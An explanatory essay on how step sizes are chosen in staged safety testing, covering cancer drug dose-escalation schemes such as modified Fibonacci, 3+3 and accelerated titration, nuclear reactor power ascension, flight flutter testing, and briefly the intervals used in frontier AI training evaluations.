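# Choosing step sizes in drug-dose escalation, reactor power ascension, flight testing and frontier AI training

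## What a test increment is and what it has to achieve

Staged testing means raising a dangerous quantity a little at a time and checking for harm at each level before going higher. People use it when they cannot determine by calculation alone where harm begins, as with the dose of a new drug or the speed of a new aircraft. The increment (or step) is the planned rise in the tested quantity between one safety check and the next. A step that is too large can take the test far beyond the level at which harm begins, while one that is too small uses up time and test subjects and can leave testers comparing two levels too close together for any test to tell apart.

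Cancer doctors give a new drug to a few patients at a low dose and then give the next few a higher dose, often raising it by the shrinking percentages of the modified Fibonacci scheme. Operators bring a new nuclear reactor to full power in stages, stopping at roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters. Test pilots fly a new aircraft at gradually higher speeds, partly to check for flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration that can destroy the structure within seconds. More recently, developers of the most capable AI models have tested for dangerous abilities at intervals measured in training computation (each fourfold increase, for instance) or in months.

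### The parts of a staged test

A reactor start-up shows all the parts clearly. Operators raise power in increments of about 25% of the licensed maximum. After each increase, they hold power steady and run tests. The evidence comes from these tests, which show how power is distributed in the core, whether the heat balance is correct, and whether the pressure boundary leaks. Somebody then decides whether to raise power again. In its guidance *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), which is not legally binding, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks operators to set hold points, which are power levels where they stop until designated people have evaluated the results and approved going on.

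The rule for continuing sets in advance what those people must find. At the 25% stop, inspectors who follow the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (1980) check that the operator has finished every test, resolved every anomaly, and extrapolated the results so far and compared them with the plant's predicted behaviour. The remaining part is the retreat, the plan for a failed check. A reactor crew can lower the power. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017), which covers the first trials of a drug in humans, forbids a trial to repeat any dose that has met a stopping rule and allows the next group only a lower or an intermediate one.

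A pause is a hold point only if named people can refuse to go on. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set a condition for continuing by restating the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The company later committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. These reports remain a main part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Publishing them on a schedule brings the evidence together regularly, but does not by itself stop the company from scaling up further.

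The quantity being increased can be the hardest part of a test increment to get right. Stepping upward makes sense only if more of the quantity means more danger, which is sometimes not the case. Jespersen (2021), in *Deconstructing Myths about the Build-up Approach*, gives the example of the T-6B, a training aircraft that rolls slowly at low and medium speeds. A pilot who cautiously starts with a small sideways movement of the stick ends a full roll in a steep dive, so the larger movement is safer to try first. Drugs have a milder version of the problem, because the amount that reaches the bloodstream can rise faster than the dose. The European Medicines Agency advises smaller increments where there is evidence of this.

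AI developers disagree about which quantity to use for measuring increments. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits in loss and other measurements, and to cross none of them until their ability to monitor AI behaviour has reached a set milestone, so the limits would in effect be hold points. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but said it has drawbacks as a limit, and noted that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training,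 but*, pointed out that the two companies cut text into pieces of different sizes, so their figures for loss per piece are not comparable.

Testing at fixed time intervals does not solve this problem either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted OpenAI's published figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If tests are six months apart, loss now falls by about 0.078 between them, seven times the earlier 0.011.

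### Three ways to space the steps

There are three ways to set the steps. Steps of equal amounts add the same number of units each time, while steps of equal ratios multiply the level by the same number. That number is the step ratio, the new level divided by the old one, so a rise of 40% is a step ratio of 1.4. The third way is to use fractions of a maximum worked out in advance, such as a reactor's rated power.

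Suppose testers have to raise a quantity from 10 units to 160 without knowing where harm begins. The table gives the first harmful level each schedule reaches if harm begins at 15 units, and if it begins at 90. The figure in brackets is the overshoot, which is how far that level is above the point where harm begins, given here as a ratio.

| Spacing | Levels | Steps | Harm begins at 15 | Harm begins at 90 |
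|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts (add 30) | 10, 40, 70, 100, 130, 160 | 5 | 40 (2.7) | 100 (1.1) |
| Equal ratios (double) | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | 4 | 20 (1.3) | 160 (1.8) |
| Quarters of a known maximum | 10, 40, 80, 120, 160 | 4 | 40 (2.7) | 120 (1.3) |

Doubling does best if harm begins low and worst if it begins high, because the last doubling adds 80 units at once. Steps of a quarter of the maximum are nearly the same as steps of equal amounts, but testers who use quarters already have a maximum of 160 from a design calculation, and they check that calculation at each stop. If the designers were so wrong that harm began at 15, the first stop, at 40, would already be nearly three times the level at which harm begins.

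For a given number of steps, equal ratios keep the largest ratio as small as possible. Let *R* be the top of the range divided by the bottom (16 in the example). The ratios of any *n* steps across the range must multiply to *R*, so the largest is at least the *n*th root of *R*, and equals it only when all the ratios are equal. A constant ratio therefore minimises the worst possible overshoot for a tester who measures overshoot as a ratio and has no idea where in the range harm begins. A tester with good reason to expect harm near the top should take smaller steps there.

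### How far a step can overshoot, and how many steps it takes

Suppose each step multiplies the level by *r*, harm begins at an unknown level *L*, and every check detects harm reliably and at once. If *x* is the last level to pass, *L* is above *x* and no higher than the next level, *rx*. The overshoot, *rx* / *L*, is therefore always less than *r*, so doublings can overshoot by a factor of nearly 2 but no more. If *L* is equally likely to lie anywhere within the step on a logarithmic scale, the typical overshoot is the square root of *r*, or about 1.4 for doublings.

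After *n* steps the level has risen by a factor of *r* to the power *n*. Setting that equal to *R* gives the number of steps:

*n* = ln *R* / ln *r*, rounded up to a whole number.

Smaller steps limit the worst overshoot but require more holds. Covering a thousandfold range takes 5 steps at a ratio of 4, 10 at a ratio of 2, and 20 at a ratio of 1.41. Reducing the worst overshoot ratio to its square root doubles the number of holds.

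The OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022), an international guideline for testing chemicals, describes a rat test whose step ratio was derived rather than inherited. The test estimates the dose that kills half the animals. The laboratory doses one rat at a time, usually 48 hours apart. If the rat survives, the next one gets about 3.16 times as much (the square root of 10); if it dies, the next dose is lower by the same factor. The usual starting dose is 175 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but a laboratory that climbed from 1.75 to 1,750 would cover a thousandfold range in ln 1000 / ln 3.16 = 6 steps, or twelve days at 48 hours each.

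The 3.2 comes from the steepness of the dose-response curve. Rats differ in how much poison they can tolerate, and the guideline treats the logarithm of that tolerance as following a bell curve. The slope is one divided by the standard deviation of the bell curve, and the laboratory sets the step ratio at 10 to the power 1/slope. Each step is therefore one standard deviation. For example, one step goes from the dose that kills 16% of rats to the dose that kills 50%, and the next goes to the dose that kills 84%. If the slope is unknown, the laboratory uses a default of 2, which gives a step ratio of 3.2.

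For a substance with a slope of 8, the same rule gives a ratio of 1.33, and the climb takes 24 steps and 48 days. A laboratory that used 3.2 instead would cross four standard deviations in one step, and could go from a dose that kills about 2% of rats to one that kills about 98% without testing any dose in between. The OECD test is meant to find a lethal dose efficiently, not to avoid one, so it does not justify a ratio of 3.2 for people. Other fields can still use its method of deriving the step size from how steeply harm increases.

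### What the model leaves out

The bound on overshoot fails when harm comes late. If the testers take *k* more steps before the harm shows, the overshoot can reach *r* to the power *k* + 1. The OECD describes its method as impractical for substances that kill after five days or more. A laboratory that kept dosing every 48 hours would have gone up two more steps before the first death on day five, and the overshoot could reach 3.16 cubed, about 32. Human trials run the same risk, and the European Medicines Agency gives the example of a serious event on day seven in a trial that bases its decisions on 48 hours of data. The agency therefore wants each review to cover all the earlier groups again. It lets a sponsor lengthen the review time within set limits but requires a formal amendment to shorten it.

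Noisy or weak tests have a similar effect. If a check misses real harm three times in ten, escalation continues at least one step too far in three out of ten cases where harm is present. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes a light aircraft, the Transavia PL12/T-400, that showed no flutter in its 1986 flight tests. The crew had shaken the structure only with control movements and whatever turbulence they met. On a later flight in rough weather, the rudder and tail boom oscillated violently.

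Some harm gives no warning, but the formulas treat the first harmful level as something testers can observe and back away from. Kehoe writes that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. A bound on how far a step overshoots does little to protect a crew that cannot survive any overshoot.

### Four questions to put to an increment

The European Medicines Agency comes close to giving a general method for choosing a step size. It tells sponsors to consider how steep the toxicity curve is, how uncertain they are about it, and how reliably doctors can spot harm before it becomes serious or irreversible. With one addition from statistics, these become four questions that also apply outside medicine.

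A step should be large enough for the tests to detect its effect. In the rat test, with a slope of 2, a step ratio of 1.1 from the median lethal dose would raise the expected death rate from 50% to about 53%. A laboratory would need thousands of rats at each dose to see that difference. Steps this small are not dangerous in themselves, but the holds between them yield almost no information, and a team can easily mistake a long run of unchanged results for evidence of safety.

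If a model predicts what will happen at the next level, each hold tests the model as well as the machine or the patient, and a wrong prediction is a reason to shorten the next step even when nothing has gone wrong yet. Reactor inspectors look for this comparison of predictions with results. In flight testing, simply extending the trend of past measurements works badly. Kehoe warns that the trend in damping (how quickly a vibration dies away) cannot be extrapolated accurately to higher speeds. The engineering magazine Tech Briefs describes a tool called the flutterometer, which predicts unstable conditions from the current test point so that a crew can judge how large an increase to the next one is safe.

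The severity of an overshoot depends on more than the step ratio. Reaching 1.3 times the threshold may mean a few more headaches or a lost aircraft, depending on how steeply harm grows and who bears it. Uncertainty about the steepness is also a reason for smaller steps, because if harm grows faster than expected, a tolerable overshoot can become a bad one. Consent and expected benefit also matter. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to push healthy volunteers up to the highest dose they can tolerate, though it allows that design in patients.

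Lowering the quantity does not always undo what the higher level did. A reactor that has run at power has built up radioactive fission products, and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that faults in design or construction are easier to fix if they are found before the plant has produced much power. Testers can sometimes design a step so that they can interrupt it. For intravenous drugs, the European Medicines Agency suggests that a slow infusion may be better than a single injection, because a doctor can stop an infusion partway through.

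## Cancer drug trials: dose steps fixed in advance

A phase I cancer trial usually gives a new drug to people for the first time, mainly to find the dose for later trials. Doctors have traditionally assumed that a higher dose works better against a tumour but also does more harm, so they look for the highest dose that patients can tolerate. Most volunteers have cancer that has progressed despite standard treatment. Rubinstein and Simon explain in *Phase I Clinical Trial Design* that raising the dose too fast exposes patients to excessive toxicity, while raising it too slowly denies them a dose that might help.

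A dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) is a side effect severe enough to count against raising the dose. Doctors grade side effects on a scale where 5 is death, and a DLT is usually grade 3 or worse during the first course of treatment. The maximum tolerated dose (MTD) is the highest dose with an acceptable rate of DLTs. Le Tourneau, Lee and Siu (2009), in *Dose Escalation Methods in Phase I Cancer Clinical Trials*, put the acceptable rate at between 20% and 33% in most trials. They also warn that European and Japanese reports use "MTD" for the lowest dose that is too toxic, which is one level above the American MTD.

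### Where the first dose comes from

Toxicologists first find the dose that kills 10% of mice (the LD10), in milligrams per square metre of body surface. On that scale the mouse LD10 is roughly equal to the human maximum tolerated dose (MTD), and doctors start the trial at a tenth of the mouse LD10. Scaling by body weight is less reliable. *Mouse to Man* (Schneiderman, 1967) mentions researchers who gave an elephant LSD at a dose per kilogram that would have suited a person, with disastrous results.

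Rubinstein and Simon cite a review of about 90 drugs in which mouse data alone could not safely predict the human MTD in about 20% of cases. Laboratories therefore test a second species, usually the dog in America and the rat in Europe. If a third of the dog LD10 is lower than a tenth of the mouse LD10, doctors start at the lower dose.

Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, wrote that these fractions clearly came from personal experience. He thought the right fraction should depend on how steeply toxicity rises with dose, and he wanted investigators to state the slope they were assuming. A 1986 British manual, *Operation manual for control of production, preclinical toxicology and phase I trials*, allowed a sixth of the mouse LD10 if that amount did not endanger dogs, and recommended a tenth where there were no dog data. *Evaluation of rodent-only toxicology for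 early clinical trials with novel cancer therapeutics* (1999) lists five reviews, published between 1966 and 1981, that found the tenth safe, and adds that later experience had largely confirmed them.

Schneiderman wrote that doctors must come up to the proper dose from below. Up-and-down dosing like that in the OECD's rat test, which kills many of the animals, is unacceptable in people. Even if it killed no one, a simple up-and-down rule would do badly in patients because it settles on a dose that causes severe toxicity in about half of them, as Le Tourneau and colleagues note.

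### Schneiderman's scheme and the one that took its name

Schneiderman considered several ways of raising the dose and found none fully satisfactory. The one he liked least, suggested in 1962, starts at a dose *d*, adds a small amount Δ, and then goes to *d* + 2Δ, *d* + 4Δ, *d* + 8Δ and so on. If *d* and Δ are both 10, the doses are 10, 20, 30, 50, 90 and 170. Many physicians felt that the growing jumps created too much risk of reaching a very toxic dose.

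He took his alternative, Fibonacci search, from the mathematician Richard Bellman, who had described it "in another context". It finds the peak of a single-peaked curve with as few measurements as possible, using spacing from the Fibonacci series, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Schneiderman had not seen it published as a way of finding doses, but he liked the idea of steps that get smaller as the dose rises.

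To use it, doctors choose a starting dose, a highest possible dose and a number of steps *N*. For example, they might choose a starting dose of 10, a highest dose of 130 and five steps. A Fibonacci series of *N* + 1 = 6 terms is 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with gaps of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 5. Doctors reverse the gaps to get 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 12. The doses span a range of 120, so each unit of gap is a dose increase of 10, and the doses are 10, 60, 90, 110, 120 and 130.

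The modified Fibonacci scheme in use today instead raises the dose by 100%, then 67%, 50% and 40%, and by 33% at each later step. The table compares the two schemes from the same starting dose.

| Dose level | Schneiderman: dose | Rise | Step ratio | Modern: dose | Rise | Step ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | | 10 | | |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | 6.00 | 20 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 1.50 | 33 | 13 | 1.67 |
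| 4 | 110 | 20 | 1.22 | 50 | 17 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 120 | 10 | 1.09 | 70 | 20 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 130 | 10 | 1.08 | 93 | 23 | 1.33 |

In Schneiderman's scheme the absolute steps shrink from 50 units to 10, whereas in the modern one they grow from 10 units to 23 and only the percentages shrink. The difference matters most if the drug is more toxic than the animal tests suggested. If harm begins at 15, the first harmful dose in the modern scheme is 20, or 1.3 times that threshold, while in Schneiderman's it is 60, or 4 times the threshold. Adding steps to Schneiderman's scheme barely helps. With ten steps instead of five, the first still covers 38% of the range, taking the dose from 10 to 56, and most of the extra steps fall near the top, so the scheme is cautious only if the danger lies there.

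Bellman's mathematics does not justify using Fibonacci steps for doses either. Fibonacci search is efficient because it closes in on a peak by measuring on both sides of it, but doctors cannot deliberately test doses above the maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

Schneiderman listed questions he could not settle. If patients reach the top dose without toxicity, doctors could set a higher top dose and begin a new search, but its first jump would almost always be larger than the last jump of the old search. In the example, a new search from 130 to 250 would begin with a jump of 50, after a last jump of 10. He asked how anyone could justify that in a program dedicated to "creeping up". Doctors could instead keep raising the dose by the last small step, but the search would be less efficient. He also knew of no guide for choosing the number of steps, and he did not know how many patients each dose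 needed or whether that number should change as the dose rose.

The modern percentages avoid the problem with the top dose because they need neither a top dose nor a fixed number of steps. Their origin is less clear. Rubinstein and Simon trace the decreasing increments to Schneiderman, but his paper does not contain the percentages. *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) cites a 1971 trial report for them. The percentages are not Fibonacci ratios. After the first few numbers in the Fibonacci sequence, each is about 1.62 times the one before, so a trial that followed the sequence upward would raise the dose by about 62% at each step.

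### The 3+3 rule

How many patients to treat at each dose became a matter of convention too. Jaki and colleagues trace what doctors call the 3+3 rule to a course on clinical pharmacology held in Brussels in May 1972. It governed nearly 97% of the phase I trials published in 2007 and 2008. In the version Rubinstein and Simon describe, doctors treat three patients at a dose and count those who have a DLT:

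- If none has one, the next three patients get the next dose up.
- If one has, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial goes up only if none of them has a DLT.
- If two or more have, the climb stops. Doctors bring the number treated at the previous dose up to six, and go lower still if two of those six have a DLT.

The MTD is then the highest dose at which no more than one of six patients had a DLT.

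Three patients provide very little evidence. If 55% of all patients would have a DLT at some dose, the chance that three in a row have none is 0.45 cubed, or about 9%. Three patients without a DLT therefore rule out rates above 55% with 90% confidence, but not lower rates. By the same arithmetic, doctors would need six patients, all without a DLT, to rule out a rate above a third, and 22 to rule out a rate above 10%. One DLT in six patients is hardly more informative. *AplusB* (2016), a paper about a web tool for checking such designs, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 64% for the DLT rate in that case.

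Rubinstein and Simon calculated how often the rule stops the climb at a dose, given the true DLT rate there. Turned round, their figures give the chance that the trial goes higher:

| True DLT rate at this dose | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the trial goes higher | 91% | 71% | 49% | 31% | 17% | 8% |

At a DLT rate of 30%, about the most that doctors will usually accept, the rule is about as likely to let escalation continue as to stop it. It protects patients mainly because the trial has to pass every dose on the way up, which usually gives doctors several chances to detect a dangerous drug. Rubinstein and Simon put the chance at 85% to 90% that the chosen MTD has a true DLT rate between about 10% and 45%, for a wide variety of dose-toxicity curves.

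Hather and Mackey (2008), in *Some notable properties of the standard oncology phase I design*, worked out the worst case. They imagined a drug that causes no DLTs below a certain dose, then causes them at a constant rate at that dose and every higher one. If that rate is 25%, the rule has a 57% chance of declaring one of the unsafe doses to be the MTD. Real toxicity usually keeps rising with dose, so 57% is an upper limit.

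The rule can also stop too early. In an example from *AplusB*, four doses have true DLT rates of 5%, 10%, 33% and 60%, and the trial has a 50% chance of choosing the dose with the 10% rate. Hather and Mackey also say it is not uncommon for doctors to recognise an event as a DLT only after several other patients have had it, by which time the next group may already be on a higher dose.

### Step size and group size together

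The risk of a dose step depends on both its size and the number of patients who test it. Hather and Mackey compared the 3+3 rule with versions that use the same counts of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs) but groups of two or four patients. In their worst case, with a constant DLT rate of 25%, their formulas give a 77% chance of choosing an unsafe dose with groups of two, 57% with three and 40% with four. But the version with groups of four always has at least a 30% chance of choosing a dose with a DLT rate below 15%, which may be too weak to work, even when higher doses would be acceptable.

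The effect of the step ratio depends on how much patients differ. Norris (2020), in *What Were They Thinking?*, treats each patient as having a personal dose limit and assumes that the logarithms of these limits follow a bell curve. Suppose that about two-thirds of patients have a limit between half and twice the median, and that a trial has just passed a dose at which 10% of patients would have a DLT. At about four times that dose, more than 75% would. The next table gives the chance that the trial reaches the higher dose.

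| Patients per group | Doubling the dose (2 steps) | Raising it by a third (5 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 4% |
| 3 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.03% |

If the dose doubles at each step, the trial tests only one dose in between, at which 39% of patients would have a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT). If it rises by a third at each step, the trial tests four, with DLT rates of 19%, 33%, 49% and 65%, and has to pass them all. In this example, using the smaller step improves safety far more than adding a patient or two to each group. A team would need much larger groups to keep the risk as low while doubling the dose.

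Small steps take more time, and they also make the trial more likely to stop too early, because two unlucky patients at any added dose level can end it. If a trial has to pass five doses that each have a true DLT rate of 10%, it stops too early nearly 40% of the time. Jaki and colleagues likewise argue that because the rule ignores what happened at other doses, adding levels makes it more likely to choose too low a dose. Very wide spacing can leave no planned dose close to the right one. They give the example of a drug with four planned doses, of which two are almost harmless and two would harm nearly everyone.

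Norris compares the dose step with the spread of dose limits between patients and with the dose increase that makes one patient's side effects one grade worse. If the step is much smaller than the spread, chance differences between the patients who enrol hide the effect of the higher dose. If it is larger than the increase that adds a grade, one step can turn a mild side effect into a DLT, and two steps can turn a DLT into a death. He finds that a step between the two keeps the chance of a fatal toxicity below about 10% in 3+3 trials with four to six dose levels, provided the planned doses include the median patient's limit. A doubling falls in this range when patients' limits vary by less than a factor of two and side effects take more than a doubling to worsen by one grade.

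For some drugs no such step exists, because patients differ in tolerance by more than the margin between one toxicity grade and the next. Norris warns that larger steps may then do excessive harm. He proposes that regulators and ethics committees ask a trial's sponsor how much variation between patients the planned step implies, and how many deaths the sponsor expects as a result. He says the US Food and Drug Administration offers only vague suggestions about how a drug's pharmacology should shape the trial's design.

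### What trials do under the name

Most trial reports state only that the doses followed a modified Fibonacci sequence. *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?* (Penel and Kramar, 2012) compared the actual doses in 81 single-drug trials that used the label, drawn from 327 phase I trials published between 1997 and 2008 in five cancer journals. It was the most common method, though the paper reports its share as 81 of 198 trials (41%) in the summary and 92 of 197 (46%) in the main text.

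The median trial was close to the textbook scheme but slightly more cautious, with step ratios of 2.00, 1.50 and then mostly about 1.33. Individual trials varied widely. By the fifth dose level, the textbook scheme reaches about 7 times the starting dose, while the median trial had reached 5.3 times, the slowest 1.2 times and the fastest 33 times. At least one team seems to have doubled the dose at every step and called it modified Fibonacci, because the highest doses recorded at levels 8 to 12 are exactly those that doubling produces: 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 times the starting dose.

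Penel and Kramar are also inconsistent about the range of single steps. Their summary gives ratios from 0.80 to 2.08, but their discussion gives changes from a cut of 20% to a rise of 208%, which would be a ratio of 3.08. Either way, the label is a poor guide to how fast a trial raised the dose. In 13 of the 81 trials, at least one increase was well above the planned one. Penel and Kramar conclude that researchers should drop the label and report each dose, and they cite in support a 2006 letter by G. A. Omura on phase I trials and Fibonacci.

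Even a trial that plans the standard steps may not keep to them. *Clinical aspects of a phase I trial of 5,6-dimethylxanthenone-4-acetic acid (DMXAA)* (2003) describes a trial that started at 6 milligrams per square metre, a tenth of the mouse LD10, with three patients planned at each level. The standard percentages would give doses of 6, 12, 20, 30, 42 and 56. But the protocol let the investigators change the steps based on drug levels in the blood or their own judgement, and a later amendment let them use results from a parallel British trial.

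### The argument for large early steps

The usual reason for doubling the dose at the first step is that the MTD is probably still far away. Rubinstein and Simon explain that the early levels should be low enough for large steps to be safe. This fits how doctors choose the starting dose. If the mouse LD10 predicts the human MTD correctly, the trial starts at a tenth of the MTD, and the standard percentages raise the dose to 9.3 times the start after five increases and 12.4 times after six. Doctors who trust the mouse prediction therefore have good reason to take smaller steps as they approach the predicted MTD. *Guidelines for preclinical and early phase clinical assessment of novel radiosensitisers* (2011), on drugs that make tumours more sensitive to radiation, gives a similar reason for shrinking the steps, which is to reduce the risk of unexpected severe toxicity.

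The weakness is that the percentages depend on how many steps the trial has taken, not on how close the dose is to harm. The human MTD of doxorubicin, a widely used chemotherapy drug, is five times the mouse LD10, or 50 times the standard starting dose. After five increases, a trial of such a drug would still be below a fifth of the MTD, and each further step would raise the dose by only a third, so it would take six more to pass the MTD. If the mouse data instead overestimate the dose people can tolerate, the trial takes its largest percentage steps at dangerous doses.

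Escalating too slowly leaves many patients on weak doses. Le Tourneau and colleagues looked at 21 first-in-human trials that used the 3+3 rule for cancer drugs that were later approved, and found that more than half had six or more dose levels. The trial of imatinib, a leukaemia drug, had 14 levels and 83 patients. At the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, 23% of patients in phase I trials between 1991 and 1993 received less than half the eventual maximum tolerated dose (MTD).

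When Simon, Rubinstein and others compared trial designs in 1997, they replaced the standard percentages with fixed steps of 40%. Rubinstein and Simon report that they did so because they felt the Fibonacci approach had no real justification. The evidence supports that judgement. The starting dose is based on long experience, and it is reasonable to slow down near the expected MTD, but neither point justifies choosing 67% or 33% over some other figure. Penel and Kramar say the scheme has survived because it is old, looks cautious, is easy to explain to patients and ethics committees, and takes little statistical work. In 2022, *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* still presented it as part of the traditional 3+3 design.

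## Cancer drug trials: letting results set the next dose

Doctors who follow a fixed list of doses take the same next step whether their patients have had no side effects or several moderate ones. Since the late 1980s, statisticians have proposed trials in which the results so far help decide how fast to raise the dose. Some switch from large steps to small ones at the first signs of harm. Others use a statistical model to estimate the risk at every dose and choose the next dose from those estimates.

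### Accelerated titration

Simon, Freidlin and colleagues proposed the switch from large steps to small ones in *Accelerated Titration Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials in Oncology* (1997). The version they call design 4 works like this:

1. Doctors give one patient the starting dose.
2. As long as side effects stay mild, each new patient gets about twice the previous dose. (The doubling is really two steps of 40%, since 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96.)
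3. The fast phase ends at the first dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) or the second moderate side effect, in any course of treatment.
4. Doctors then treat more patients at that dose and continue under the 3+3 rule, with groups of three to six and steps of 40%.

One moderate side effect is not enough to end the fast phase, because doctors often cannot tell whether the drug or the illness caused it. A patient who has had only mild side effects can move to a higher dose in the next course. Design 3 is like design 4 but counts only side effects from each patient's first course. Design 2 does the same and also keeps to 40% steps throughout. Design 1, the standard for comparison, is the 3+3 rule with 40% steps.

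### The argument for 40%

Simon and colleagues chose 40% mainly because they thought it unrealistic to expect to estimate the right dose more precisely than to within 40%. Patients differ in how their bodies handle a drug, and the same patient may tolerate it better in one month than in the next. Investigators were also used to the 33% steps of the modified Fibonacci scheme.

Their own data allow a check on this. They fitted a model to 20 real phase I trials of nine drugs, which gives each patient a toxicity score for each course:

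*y* = log(*d* + *αD*) + *β* + *ε*

Here *d* is the current dose, *D* is the total from earlier courses, and *α* measures how much toxicity builds up. *β* is the patient's own sensitivity, and *ε* is the variation between courses in the same patient. A side effect is moderate if the score passes a first threshold, dose-limiting if it passes a second, and unacceptable (grade 4) if it passes a third.

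In 15 of the 20 trials, the standard deviation of *ε* was larger than one 40% step. In the median trial, it was equivalent to an 86% dose increase. Some of that variation may come from doctors mistaking symptoms of cancer for side effects, but the variation still limits what they can learn from a small step.

The measurement argument sets a lower limit on step size, because doctors would learn little from steps of 10%, but it does not show that steps of 40% are safe. Safety depends on how far the dose can rise between the first warning and serious harm, and in the fitted model this margin varied widely. In one trial of chloroquinoxaline sulfonamide, a typical patient's dose would have to rise 4.7-fold to turn a barely moderate side effect into a dose-limiting one. In one trial of 9-aminocamptothecin, a rise of 18% would be enough, and a rise of 34% would take the patient to grade 4. A single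 40% step could therefore take a patient from mild toxicity to grade 4. In seven of the 20 trials, the margin between moderate and dose-limiting toxicity was less than a doubling of the dose, so a patient in the fast phase could reach dose-limiting toxicity without first showing the moderate side effects that serve as a warning.

### Who bears the costs

Simon and colleagues used the fitted model to simulate each of the 20 trials 1,000 times under each design. The table gives averages per trial, counting each patient's worst side effect over three courses.

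| Design | Patients | At most mild toxicity | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Share with grade 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: standard groups, 40% steps | 39.9 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.9 | 18% |
| 2: single patients, 40% steps | 24.4 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 3.0 | 38% |
| 3: single patients, doubling | 20.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 53% |
| 4: as 3, with an earlier switch | 21.2 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 45% |

All four designs found the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) about equally well. Treating patients one at a time reduced the number of patients needed, and doubling the dose shortened the trial. Only the designs that doubled the dose needed fewer groups than the standard design. Design 2 needed slightly more, because it sometimes overshot the MTD and had to lower the dose.

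Simon and colleagues count patients with at most mild toxicity as undertreated. Design 4 has about 18 fewer undertreated patients than the standard design and about two more with severe toxicity. It also enrols about 19 fewer people, so most of the reduction in undertreated patients comes from the smaller trial rather than from better doses.

Patients who do enter face a higher risk of severe toxicity, 45% compared with 18% in the standard design, but only 23% of them are undertreated, compared with 58%. How much a patient benefits from avoiding undertreatment depends on the chance that the drug works, and Simon and colleagues say most patients in phase I trials would not have benefited even at the MTD. The gain is clearer for future patients, who may get a useful drug sooner and bear none of the trial's risk.

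The added harm also varied between trials. In 12 of the 20 simulated trials, designs 2 and 4 led to at most one additional patient having grade 4 toxicity. They led to more than three additional patients having it in the three trials where toxicity rose most steeply with dose, including the 9-aminocamptothecin trial.

Dancey, Freidlin and Rubinstein (2006), in *Accelerated titration designs*, reviewed 36 real trials with 911 patients. Only four trials exceeded their final recommended dose during the fast phase, and one patient died of toxicity in that phase. Another 12 died of toxicity later. Dancey and colleagues acknowledge that the fast phase may have contributed to these later deaths by taking some trials further past the recommended dose.

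The 13 deaths amount to 1.4% of patients, nearly three times the 0.5% that Dancey and colleagues quote for phase I cancer trials generally. The comparison is rough because the drugs and patients may have differed. But investigators tended to use accelerated titration for drugs from familiar classes or with little risk of severe, irreversible harm, so the higher rate is harder to dismiss as the result of riskier drugs.

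Many of the investigators also seem to have had doubts. Most of those who changed the size of the later steps cut it from 40% to between 15% and 30%. Dancey and colleagues recommend small steps for drugs that could cause severe, irreversible or fatal organ damage, particularly if toxicity rises steeply with dose.

### Choosing the dose with a model

*Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* (O'Quigley and Zohar, 2006) calls the 3+3 rule memoryless because it does not use results from other doses. The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley and others introduced in 1990, uses the results from every patient at every dose. Investigators first guess the DLT rate at each dose and choose a target rate, such as 20%. After each patient's result, a statistician updates the guesses, and the next patient gets the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

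An example that Rubinstein and Simon take from a 1995 paper by Goodman and others has six doses and this model for the DLT rate *p*:

*p* = exp(3 + *ax*) / (1 + exp(3 + *ax*))

Each dose has its own fixed value of *x*, from −5.9 for the lowest to −2.15 for the highest. The unknown is *a*, and a larger *a* means a safer drug. The investigators begin with an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 for *a*, which gives the guesses in the second column of the table below.

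In the original method, the first patient gets dose 3, which has an expected DLT rate of 20%. Suppose the patient has no DLT. By Bayes' theorem, the statistician multiplies the starting probability of each value of *a* by the chance of that result, 1 − *p*, and rescales. The mean of *a* rises to 1.56. If the patient does have a DLT, the multiplier is *p* and the mean falls to 0.36. Putting the new means into the formula gives the new estimates:

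| Dose | First guess | Estimate after no DLT | Chance that the true rate is above 20%, after no DLT | Estimate after a DLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% | 20% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.6% | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 20% | 2% | 35% | 81% |
| 4 | 35% | 7% | 45% | 84% |
| 5 | 50% | 16% | 57% | 87% |
| 6 | 70% | 41% | 75% | 90% |

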